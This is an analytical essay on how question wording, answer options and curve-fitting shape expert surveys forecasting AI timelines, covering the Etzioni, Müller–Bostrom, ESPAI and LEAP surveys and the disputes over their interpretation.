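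The first objection is correct. Etzioni's headline is about a threat to humanity, but his only question was about a date, and a distant danger can still be serious. Dafoe and Russell compared dismissing such a danger to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. They also noted that more than half of the TOP100 respondents had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher. That is better evidence about the threat than a date is, though it comes from only 29 people, and question 4 was about HLMI rather than superintelligence.

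For the second objection, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that more than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more than 25 years away. Superintelligence would take longer, so most of those respondents, if asked when they expected superintelligence, should also have chosen "more than 25 years".

We can use Müller and Bostrom's medians to estimate the chance of superintelligence by 2041, 25 years after Etzioni's poll. We assume that the chance of HLMI jumps from zero to 10% at a group's 10% date, then rises evenly to 50% and 90% at its later two dates. We also assume that once HLMI exists, superintelligence has a constant chance of arriving each year, which adds up to the group's 30-year figure. Someone who gave the overall median answers would then see about a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2041, and someone who gave the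 TOP100's would see about 8%. Both should choose "more than 25 years", as most of the fellows did.

The result depends heavily on the cutoff between answers. For 2066, fifty years after the poll, the same calculation gives 53% with the overall medians and 31% with the TOP100's. If Etzioni had set the cutoff at 50 years instead of 25, a person who held the overall medians would have chosen the earlier answer, and one who held the TOP100's would have chosen the later one. Etzioni might then have had to report that experts were divided.

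A list of periods also doesn't show how confident respondents are. A fellow who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would choose "more than 25 years", and so would one who saw a one-in-a-million chance. Most people would want to prepare for a 40% chance of something so important. Müller and Bostrom's questions about probability could distinguish these two fellows, which is probably the best argument for Dafoe and Russell's view that Etzioni's questionnaire was the inferior one.

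Dafoe and Russell joked that the same results would have supported a headline saying 75% of experts consider superintelligent AI "inevitable", since only 25% had chosen "never". That headline makes the opposite mistake, because someone who thinks superintelligence will probably come in a few centuries hasn't called it inevitable. The two headlines differ because Etzioni grouped the 67.5% who chose "more than 25 years" with the people who said "never", while Dafoe and Russell grouped them with the people who expected superintelligence sooner.

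Dafoe was not neutral. When the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, announced the reply, it called him one of its research associates. The magazine's note about him mentions only his post at Yale. This connection does not affect the argument, which anyone can check against the published figures.

Etzioni's friendly response, dated 2 November 2016 and printed below the reply, apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said his article had offered unique data and that all three of them thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said they still differed on many details but did not specifically address the point about 25 years. The disagreement may have been smaller than it appeared in the headlines. Etzioni told Carmichael that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years, and Bostrom had written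 that the medians in his survey had too little probability on late dates.

### The people who clicked "never"

Müller and Bostrom avoided a vague last category by letting respondents choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". But they left the "never" answers out of their averages: 2 for the 10% date (1.2% of respondents), 7 for the 50% date (4.1%) and 28 for the 90% date (16.5%).

Ticking "never" for the 90% date means that the chance of HLMI existing will never reach 90%, not that HLMI will never exist. Someone who thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing should name a year for the 10% and 50% dates and tick "never" for the 90% date. If everyone answered all three parts consistently, 2 people gave HLMI less than a 10% chance of ever existing, 5 gave it between 10% and 50%, 21 gave it between 50% and 90%, and the remaining 142 gave it at least 90%.

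The 7 people who ticked "never" for the 50% date are therefore the closest equivalent to Etzioni's 20 fellows, since someone who thinks an event will more likely than not happen eventually would be unlikely to answer "never". The shares are very different, at 4% and 25%. Part of the gap may be because superintelligence is harder to reach than HLMI, and part may be because the polls sampled different people. The format could also matter, since "never" was one of four answers in Etzioni's poll but a box below a menu of 2,989 years on Müller and Bostrom's form.

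Leaving out the "never" answers makes the dates look earlier, because those answers belong at the late end. A median can include them by counting "never" as later than any year, since it depends only on the order of the answers. With 170 respondents, the median lies between the 85th and 86th answers. For the 90% date, only 142 people named a year, so the median for all respondents falls at about the 60th percentile of that group. For the 50% date, 163 people named a year, and the median falls at about the 52nd percentile. For the 10% date, including the "never" answers hardly changes the median.

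Without the individual answers, we can only estimate how many years the "never" answers add. Müller and Bostrom's means are much later than their medians, which is typical of a lognormal distribution, a curve with a long tail of high values. If we count from 2013, lognormal curves with the same medians and means have standard deviations of 434 years for the 90% date and 157 years for the 50% date, fairly close to the reported 396 and 153. On these curves, including the "never" answers moves the median 90% date from 2075 to about 2100, and the median 50% date from 2040 to about 2042.

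The abstract's estimate of an even chance of HLMI around 2040 therefore hardly changes when the "never" answers are counted. But the abstract presents the nine-in-ten chance by 2075 as the median of the respondents, when it is the median only of those who thought HLMI would ever become that likely. The medians for the four groups may need larger or smaller corrections, but Müller and Bostrom do not say which groups gave the "never" answers.

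The means cannot be corrected to include "never" answers, because "never" has no numerical value. Counting each "never" as the year 5000, the latest year offered, raises the mean for the 90% date from 2183 to 2647. Counting it as the year 10,000 raises the mean to 3470. Müller and Bostrom could reasonably leave these answers out of the means, but they did not need to leave them out of the medians.

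ESPAI has a similar problem because Grace and colleagues fit a gamma curve, a standard shape for waiting times, to each participant's answers before averaging the curves. Every gamma curve eventually rises toward 100%. Suppose a participant gives HLMI a 20% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 35% within 40, and believes the chance will never exceed 40%. The fitted curve will still pass 50% at some point, and later 90%, so the average includes a forecast this person would reject. The error should be small near the years the participant was asked about, but it grows for later years.

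## How far does wording move the predicted dates?

Asking how likely a milestone is by 2043 can produce different forecasts from asking when it will become 50% likely, even when respondents can give any percentage or date. AI Impacts has tested this difference since 2016 by randomly assigning half of its ESPAI respondents to each version.

The 2023 survey is still the best evidence on the effect of wording, although AI Impacts has newer results from 2024 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The 2023 survey's anonymised answers are public, which allowed Adamczewski to reanalyse them.

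In ESPAI's fixed-years framing, respondents give the chance that AI will have reached a milestone by each of three future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they give the number of years until the milestone becomes 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Each respondent gets the same framing throughout, to limit confusion.

Both framings are ways of asking for the same opinion. Someone who sees an even chance of HLMI within 20 years should answer "50%" if asked how likely it is by then, and "20 years" if asked when the chance will reach 50%. If respondents had settled views and reported them accurately, the two halves of the sample would agree, apart from chance differences.

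In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the half of respondents given fixed years predicted an even chance of HLMI by 2057, 34 years away, while the half given fixed probabilities predicted it by 2040, 17 years away. Fixed-years questions also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The published date of 2047 combines the two halves' answers with equal weight.

A gap this large is disappointing, since forecasts would ideally depend mostly on what researchers know about AI. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, a notable difference but smaller than the 17-year difference between the two ways of asking.

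The gap is already there in the raw answers, before any processing. Under fixed probabilities, according to Adamczewski, the median respondent put a 10% chance of HLMI 5 years away, a 50% chance 20 years away and a 90% chance 50 years away. A smooth curve through those three answers shows what this half would have said about the years that the other half saw:

| Time after the 2023 survey | Median chance of HLMI, fixed years | Chance implied by the fixed-probabilities medians |
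|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | about 24% |
| 20 years | 30% | 50% |
| 40 years | 50% | about 81% |

The half of respondents asked about fixed years gave lower chances for all three periods. The same happened for a much more ordinary milestone, machines that can do a retail salesperson's job. The median respondent asked about fixed years gave a 50% chance of this by 2043, while about 85% of those asked about fixed probabilities put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier.

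### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three points, each a year and a probability. To get a date such as 2047 from thousands of these points, Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers and then average the curves.

The curve is the cumulative form of a gamma distribution. It starts at zero, rises, and levels off towards 100%. Two numbers control it: the shape, which determines whether the curve rises at once or after a delay, and the scale, which stretches it over a shorter or longer time. If F(t) is the height of the curve after t years, and the respondent gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the computer looks for the shape and scale that make this sum as small as possible:

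(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

A respondent whose three answers match the medians gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fits these answers closely, reaching 10%, 50% and 88% at those times.

The next step is to average the curves year by year into a single curve. Suppose three respondents' curves stand at 90%, 45% and 15% in 2047. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the group's date for an even chance, although none of the three would have named it.

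Averaging the years that people name gives badly distorted results, though it would be simpler than averaging probabilities. When the question fixed the probabilities and asked for years, the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. A handful of enormous answers must have caused this, perhaps from people who meant "never". In an average of probabilities, such a person contributes something close to 0%, which limits their effect on the result.

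Adamczewski criticizes the curves on two grounds. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so in general it can pass through two of a respondent's points but not all three. The sum of squares also gives equal weight to gaps of the same size, wherever they occur. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This difference of about ten percentage points cuts the chance that the milestone isn't reached by then from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5,000.

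More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor by this standard. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass exactly through all three points, the average curve barely moved. The choice between the mean and the median of respondents' probabilities at each year mattered much more. The median gives lower chances than the mean for the early years and higher ones for the late years. Adamczewski prefers the median but reports "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

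### Why would the framings disagree?

Nobody designed these surveys to find out why the framings disagree, and the possible explanations are hard to separate afterwards.

One possible reason the fixed-probabilities framing produces earlier dates than the fixed-years framing is that respondents must say when HLMI will be 90% likely, which presumes that it will be some day. A researcher who thinks HLMI has at most a 60% chance of ever arriving has no number of years to enter that matches that belief. Some may enter a million years. Others may enter a large but more respectable figure such as 100 years, and the analysis then treats these doubters as nearly sure of HLMI within a century. Under the fixed-years framing, the same researchers can express their doubt by entering probabilities such as 5%, 15% and 30%.

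This difficulty can't fully explain the gap between the two halves, though. It is greatest at 90% and hardly exists at 10%, since few respondents think HLMI has less than a 10% chance of ever existing. Yet the median respondent reaches a 10% chance after 5 years in one half and after 10 years in the other.

Anchoring could also contribute. Suppose people fill in the three boxes in order and adjust too little from each answer to the next. Someone given fixed years who enters 10% for the first date will then enter percentages that are too low for the later dates. Someone given fixed probabilities who enters 5 years for the 10% chance will then enter too few years for the 50% and 90% chances. The fixed-years group would therefore predict later dates than the fixed-probabilities group, as the surveys found. But anchoring on earlier answers cannot explain a difference in the first box, because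 no answer comes before it.

The framings may also bring different things to mind. A respondent who has to name a year probably imagines that HLMI arrives and then places the event in time. One who has to judge 2033 can imagine the world in ten years, find it much like the present, and enter zero. At least 15% of the fixed-years respondents entered 0% for HLMI within ten years. The other half could not give that answer directly, because every box asked them for a number of years. This difference in what respondents imagine is perhaps the most natural explanation of the gap in the first box, but it is a guess, because the surveys recorded only their answers.

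### Which framing is closer to the truth?

Grace and colleagues say they do not know whether either framing is more accurate. HLMI, as they define it, has not arrived, so nobody can score those forecasts yet, but forecasts of narrower milestones offer an indirect check.

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) compares the 2016 forecasts for narrow tasks with what had happened by early 2023. By Levermore's count, the experts expected 9 milestones by then and 10 had happened. He also computed a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19. They would have scored 0.26 if all their forecasts had been later by a factor of 1.5, and 0.27 if all had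 been earlier by the same factor.

For HLMI, the combined forecast of 24 years differs from each framing's forecast by a factor of about 1.4. An error of that size was therefore large enough to visibly affect accuracy on the narrow tasks. But Levermore scored one set of dates and did not compare the two framings.

More recent evidence favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts did better than superforecasters and the public but still underestimated its pace. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. AI systems have solved famous open problems within about three years of the survey.

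If AI milestones keep arriving ahead of the forecasts, the framing that produces earlier dates will look better. That would be weak evidence that it draws out people's knowledge more accurately, because the same advances in language models brought many recent milestones forward at once, so they are not independent tests. If progress had been disappointing for a decade, the fixed-years framing would have looked better for an equally accidental reason.

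### Tasks against occupations

The largest gap in ESPAI is between answers to two questions about what seems to be the same event. HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) requires that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already have FAOL or be very close to it. Grace and colleagues report these combined forecasts for a 50% chance of each:

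| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A third estimate in ESPAI comes from asking respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years until their area reached human level, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The comparison is loose because reaching human level in one area takes less than reaching it in all of them.

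Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what causes it. They treat it as a framing effect only to the extent that the two questions are about the same event, and they note that the questions differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation".

Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so someone who fears a world war or a collapse of research funding should give a later date for FAOL. But few researchers can have been pessimistic enough for this to explain the whole gap. The average curve reaches about 31% by 2037 for HLMI and 10% for FAOL. If the events are the same and disruption accounts for the difference, respondents must have thought there was only about a one-in-three chance of reaching 2037 without a disaster that holds AI back.

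The lead-in questions also differ. Before the FAOL question, respondents gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over, and gave a date for that too, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached the FAOL question. The HLMI question covers every task, but nothing before it prompts respondents to think of the hardest ones. If this explains the difference in dates, the FAOL answers may be more carefully considered than the HLMI answers.

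Grace and colleagues also suggest, based on testing the questions, that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. The occupations that respondents named as the last to be automated give this only limited support. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. If picturing physical work explained the late dates, more respondents would probably have named manual jobs such as plumbing.

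Respondents may also have taken FAOL to mean that employers have actually replaced their workers. The question includes the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", but this is easy to forget. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* wrongly states that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, and a researcher working quickly through an online form could make the same mistake.

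### A date that nobody gave

The year 2116 also depends more on the fitted curves than 2047 does. In the fixed-years framing, the HLMI question covered up to 40 years ahead, and the median respondent had reached 50% by then. The FAOL question covered up to 50 years ahead, and the median answers were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. For most of this half of the sample, the 50% date for FAOL is therefore extrapolated beyond their last answer.

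Suppose one person gave exactly those median answers. A gamma curve that fits them well reaches 50% after about 158 years, a Weibull curve (another standard choice for waiting times) after about 142, and a lognormal curve after about 229. At 10, 20 and 50 years the three curves agree to within a fraction of a percentage point, so the person's answers give no reason to prefer one. The person might also think FAOL will never become more likely than not, in which case all three are wrong.

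This is slightly at odds with Adamczewski's finding that the type of curve hardly affects the average. One likely reason is that half of the respondents, the fixed-probabilities group, named distant years themselves. Their median answers for FAOL were 40, 70 and 100 years.

The average curve is hard to interpret at long range. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published method, full automation of labour (FAOL) has a 20% chance by 2051 but doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The late date results from a split in opinion, not from researchers' views about the labour market in the twenty-ninth century. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents' curves are close to zero and many others are close to 100%, with fewer in between. The average of 50% around 2116 mostly reflects the two groups being about the same size at that point.

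People who cite the survey usually avoid these difficulties by leaving FAOL out. Adamczewski looked at 20 works citing the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both. AI Impacts had also left FAOL out of its first summary of the previous survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which gives 37 years until an even chance of HLMI and describes its own omission of the FAOL data as biased.

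Adamczewski pools the answers to both questions with equal weight and reports a single forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This stops readers from choosing whichever date suits them, but it also produces a date for a question that nobody answered, halfway between tasks and occupations. Adamczewski replies that the earlier analyses already pool fixed years with fixed probabilities, so anyone who objects to pooling in principle should object to the 2047 date as well. That is fair, but the fixed-year and fixed-probability questions certainly concern the same event, while the explanations for the FAOL gap leave some doubt about whether the task and occupation questions do.

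### Comparing one survey with the next

The best-known result of the 2023 survey is that the predicted date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, from 2060 to 2047. That shift is smaller than the 17-year gap between the framings, so anyone who compares two surveys without checking the framing could mistake an effect of wording for a change in researchers' views, or miss a real change.

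If the ratio between the forecasts from the two framings was the same in 2022 as in 2023, the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years corresponds to about 26 years under fixed probabilities and 52 under fixed years. Had AI Impacts used only fixed probabilities in 2022 and only fixed years in 2023, the predicted date would have moved from 2048 to 2057. Researchers would have appeared to lose confidence in AI during the year ChatGPT came out.

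AI Impacts avoided this problem by using both framings in every survey. Fixed years presumably affected the answers in similar ways in 2022 and 2023, so most of the effect cancels when the two surveys are compared. Grace and colleagues tested the shift using only the fixed-probabilities half, where respondents name the years themselves, and found it too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.0001). They also note that even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The 2023 survey invited authors from four additional venues, but the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample.

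The direction of the change is therefore fairly secure, but its size in years still depends on the question. The date for HLMI moved by 13 years and the date for FAOL by 48. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL from 142 years to 93, so both fell by about 35%. If wording mostly multiplies people's timelines by some factor, as the twofold difference between the framings suggests, then a percentage summarizes the change better than a number of years.

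Between 2016 and 2022, the two forecasts moved in opposite directions, with the wait for HLMI falling from 45 years to 37 and the wait for FAOL rising from 120 years to 142. The FAOL figures may be less reliable because they depend so much on extrapolation. The raw answers under fixed probabilities moved more steadily from 2016 to 2023. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found medians of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of FAOL, and by 2023 these had fallen to 40, 70 and 100.

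Comparisons are harder still when the definition changes. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers who had presented at two leading machine learning conferences. Zhang and colleagues also recontacted respondents from the 2016 ESPAI to see how their forecasts had changed. The 2019 respondents expected AI to reach many milestones sooner than researchers had expected in 2016. But Zhang and colleagues defined HLMI as machines that can collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks, which is an easier target than ESPAI's. An earlier date for HLMI could therefore come from the easier target as well as a change of mind.

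## Can a choice between scenarios build in a forecast?

Surveys can avoid disputed terms such as HLMI by describing several possible futures in detail and asking which will turn out closest to the truth. LEAP's researchers tried this in the panel's first wave, in the summer of 2025. When they published the results that November, critics objected to the futures described and to how the researchers had reported the answers.

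LEAP's 339 experts come from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. Members of the public answer the same questions, as do superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Many of the questions are about things that can be measured later, such as AI's share of US electricity use. The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explain their answers in writing, so they probably think harder about their answers than people filling in a one-page form do.

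The scenario question is much broader. Murphy and colleagues wrote descriptions of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress by the end of 2030, each several paragraphs long. They told participants to consider what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. An ability counts only if AI costs no more than a human professional doing the same task and is, in general, at least as reliable. These are some of the main points:

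| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI can do almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Research | Literature reviews at PhD level, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
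| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only ordinary editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer Prize |
| Cars | None can drive everywhere a person can | Some can | They are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

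On average, the experts gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one, which leaves about 49% for the moderate one. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 14%, and the public gave it 26%.

None of the three scenarios describes stagnation. A participant who expected AI to be about as capable in 2030 as in 2025 had no option lower than "slow", which includes coffee-making robots.

### The missing option

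In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) called the slow scenario "extremely aggressive". In her view, it already describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something close to it. She worried that the scenarios could anchor respondents. Someone who expects little progress can still favour the slow scenario, but reading three ambitious descriptions may make ambitious progress seem more normal and lead them to give the other two scenarios more weight than they otherwise would. Bouchard would have made the lowest scenario one in which AI stagnates or improves only modestly.

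Connacher Murphy, the first author of the LEAP report, replied below Bouchard's post that the question was about the "best matching" scenario, so the slow one also covers anything slower. A fuller set of scenarios would have taken longer to read, and tired respondents give worse answers. Other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some panelists had the opposite complaint to Bouchard's, because they thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

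The "best matching" wording gave pessimists a way to answer, but it doesn't rule out anchoring, since people can fully understand an option and still be influenced by the list it appears in.

The other questions help only a little. In one, Murphy and colleagues used forecaster Nate Silver's six-level scale to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. The lowest level is for inventions like a leading brand of windscreen wipers, and the highest is for events like the rise of humans. Experts gave a 63% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity or the car, and a 37% chance that it would matter less. The scale allows for very little impact, but it measures AI's impact by 2040 rather than its abilities by 2030, so it can't show how many experts expected almost no progress in AI by 2030.

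Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the Forecasting Research Institute, defended the question differently, arguing that respondents would have given the slow scenario more than 28% if they had found it wildly ambitious. Bouchard replied that if it had received 95%, a defender could have said that respondents had seen past the framing. If a high and a low figure would both count as evidence against a framing effect, neither is evidence. She was right that only comparing versions of the question can settle this.

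One test would be to offer a random half of the panel a stagnation scenario as well. If the list of scenarios doesn't affect answers, any share that goes to stagnation should come out of the slow scenario's 28%, and the other two should stay at 49% and 23%. If those two fell, the original list had biased answers towards faster progress.

A lean towards equal shares doesn't explain the public's answers very well. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparable forecasts, yet gave the rapid scenario a larger share than the experts did. If people who know less about a subject lean more towards equal shares, a list of three scenarios would pull the public's answer towards 33%, which might account for this difference. But equal shares would also put 33% on the top two levels of the six-level scale, and the public gave those levels only 22%, compared with 32% from the experts.

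### The slow scenario at the end of 2026

Four years before the date in the question, AI has already passed some parts of the slow scenario, while other parts still look difficult.

Software is the clearest case. The evaluation group METR estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes a skilled human, for an AI model to complete it half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated this length at up to 27 hours for the best public models on new tasks with checkable answers. Freelance jobs also involve vague requests and clients who change their minds, but 27 hours is well above the 8 hours in the slow scenario.

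Research is harder to judge. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. AI systems have since solved some famous open problems in mathematics, but this doesn't show how often they can do the same in other fields.

The evidence on office assistance is weaker. In the slow scenario, AI matches a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks that take up to an hour. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score on a test of simple computer tasks rose from 24.5% to 72.6%, above the median forecast of 60%. This was fast progress, but to tell whether AI matches an assistant, we would also need to know how well people do on the same tasks.

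Two other items required little or no progress. The slow scenario has no car that can drive everywhere, which was also true in 2025, and its example of factory automation is handling silicon wafers, which machines already did. The items on songs, short stories and customer complaints are hard to judge without blind tests or company records.

Household robots are the best support for Bouchard's objection. In a comment on a later post by the blogger titotal, she noted that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. She also cited a Morgan Stanley analyst, known for optimism about robotics, who expected a general-purpose robot for chores in about 2035. Both forecasts are for a more capable machine than the slow scenario's robot, which can take a long time, needs a consistent environment and sometimes asks for help. Still, they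 make it hard to call that robot a minimum that everybody should have expected by 2030.

The slow scenario therefore mixed items that AI had nearly reached in 2025 with items it might still miss in 2030. This may be why some panelists thought the scenario had already happened while Bouchard put its chance at well under 1 in 1,000. Her estimate looks far too low for the parts that need only software.

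Fast progress since 2025 makes LEAP's scenarios look more sensible, but it doesn't settle whether the list of options was neutral, because we don't know what participants would have answered with a different list. Suppose economists in a survey must say whether inflation next year will be closest to 4%, 6% or 8%. An economist who expects 1% has to choose 4%. If inflation then turns out to be 6%, the options were realistic, but we still don't know how many economists expected 1%.

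The missing option also affected the report's summary. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 28% chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels". But the answers don't show whether an expert who favoured the slow scenario expected a plateau or expected robots in the kitchen and AI that could do half of all day-long software jobs.

### Was it a forecast of superintelligence?

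LEAP's first three waves included no question about when superintelligence would arrive, but some readers took the results as a forecast of it. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that superintelligent AI would take much longer to arrive than the industry had promised. Murphy and colleagues themselves compared the 23% for the rapid scenario with company leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029.

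The rapid scenario includes AI that can surpass the best human minds, but it also includes many other advances. Someone could expect AI to outdo every human scientist by 2030 and still find the moderate scenario a better match because they don't expect robots to be fixing plumbing by then. One LEAP expert predicted rapid progress in most fields but only moderate progress in robotics.

Participants also used the same evidence to support different scenarios. In their written explanations, two of them extended METR's trend to 2030 or shortly before and concluded that AI would be able to do software tasks that take people weeks or months. One thought this mostly resembled the moderate scenario, and the other cited it as a reason to expect the rapid one. If a survey reported only the percentages, these two would appear to disagree about the future of AI, although on this point they disagreed only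 about which scenario their forecast fit.

### A share is not a probability

The 23% came from asking LEAP's participants to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose the rapid scenario at the end of 2030. They did not estimate the chance of rapid progress itself, but the first version of the report presented their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios.

To see the difference, imagine three forecasters who all predict that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid":

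- Maria is sure that progress will be moderate and that 30% of the panel will exaggerate it. She sees no chance of rapid progress.
- David sees a 30% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid". Otherwise, he thinks, nobody will. His average is 30%, which is also his probability of rapid progress.
- Elena sees a 60% chance of rapid progress but expects only half the panel to recognise it, and nobody to choose "rapid" if it doesn't happen. Half of 60% is again 30%.

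Respondents who put the probability at 0%, 30% or 60% can therefore all give the same answer. Bouchard compared the mistake to reading a candidate's predicted share of the vote as the chance of winning. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, titotal separated three questions that the LEAP report had confused. The survey asked participants what share of the panel will choose "rapid" progress. The report's main text presented their answers as estimates of how likely rapid progress is, while a footnote described them as estimates of how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice.

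One of titotal's examples has a forecaster who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. This person thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it if not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The same sum gives the average share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if 90% of panelists would choose it when progress will be rapid and 20% when it won't. If the experts all expected these shares, the published prediction of 23% would mean that they saw only about a 4% chance of rapid progress. If they instead expected 10% of the panel to be wrong in either case, that chance would be about 16%. The published figure could therefore have considerably overstated their belief in rapid progress, though Elena's case shows that it could also have understated it.

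Even the best answer to the actual question depends on how the researchers score it. If they penalise squared error, as titotal says LEAP does, the forecaster in the example should give the average share, 36%. If they penalise absolute error, the forecaster should give 20%, the share in the more likely case. Few people will work this out in the middle of a long survey.

Many participants probably misread the question. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted in a comment on Bouchard's post that he had thought it asked for the chance that each scenario would win the most votes. The question and its scenarios fill three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end about what to predict. If some participants gave probabilities and others gave vote shares, the 23% is an average of two different quantities.

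LEAP's researchers asked about the panel because they wanted to score the forecasts in 2030, and they can count votes but cannot objectively measure whether progress was "rapid". Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that the question separates a person's own view from the panel's, so a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful prediction about everyone else. But as titotal replied, one number cannot separate the two. A person who predicts 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panel will answer at random.

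By early December 2025, the researchers had corrected the report to state that the average expert predicts 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger objected that the problem had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that it did not invalidate the rest of the work. But correcting the wording can't reveal what the participants believed about AI. To find that out, titotal recommended asking them directly for the probability of each scenario, and then asking separately what the panel would choose.

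### Percentages and odds

During the dispute, Bouchard also cited an earlier Forecasting Research Institute experiment on existential risk, by Karger and colleagues, as evidence of how much a survey's design can matter. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among participants who answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million among those who saw example odds and answered in the form "1 in X".

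Murphy replied that this was a problem with measuring very small probabilities, distinct from the effect of question phrasing. The reply has some merit. A person who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may enter 1% or 5% because these look small, whereas the "1 in X" form makes it easy to enter a much smaller number. The format should matter far less for a probability near 25%, since "1 in 4" is just as easy to write. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how much LEAP's scenario figures might shift.

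Whole-percentage answer options matter more in surveys that ask about unlikely events. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, a respondent who thought superintelligence had a 1-in-1,000 chance of arriving within two years of HLMI had to choose between 0% and 1%. This rounding hardly affects a median of 10%, but a survey with these options can't distinguish respondents who think an event is unlikely from those who would be astonished by it.

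### The 2026 forecasts of AGI

LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included a more direct question about timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system still qualifies if it costs up to five times as much as the human labour. This is a high standard, but lower than the one for superintelligence, which would also have to greatly surpass the best people.

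Participants gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, on that assumption, a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

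This question is better than the one about scenarios. It asks for the probability of a majority, so an answer of 30% is a probability. It also asks first whether the event will happen and then when, which Müller and Bostrom did not do for HLMI. The answers still depend partly on how participants expect the panel to judge. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks most experts will take ten years to admit it should answer 2045.

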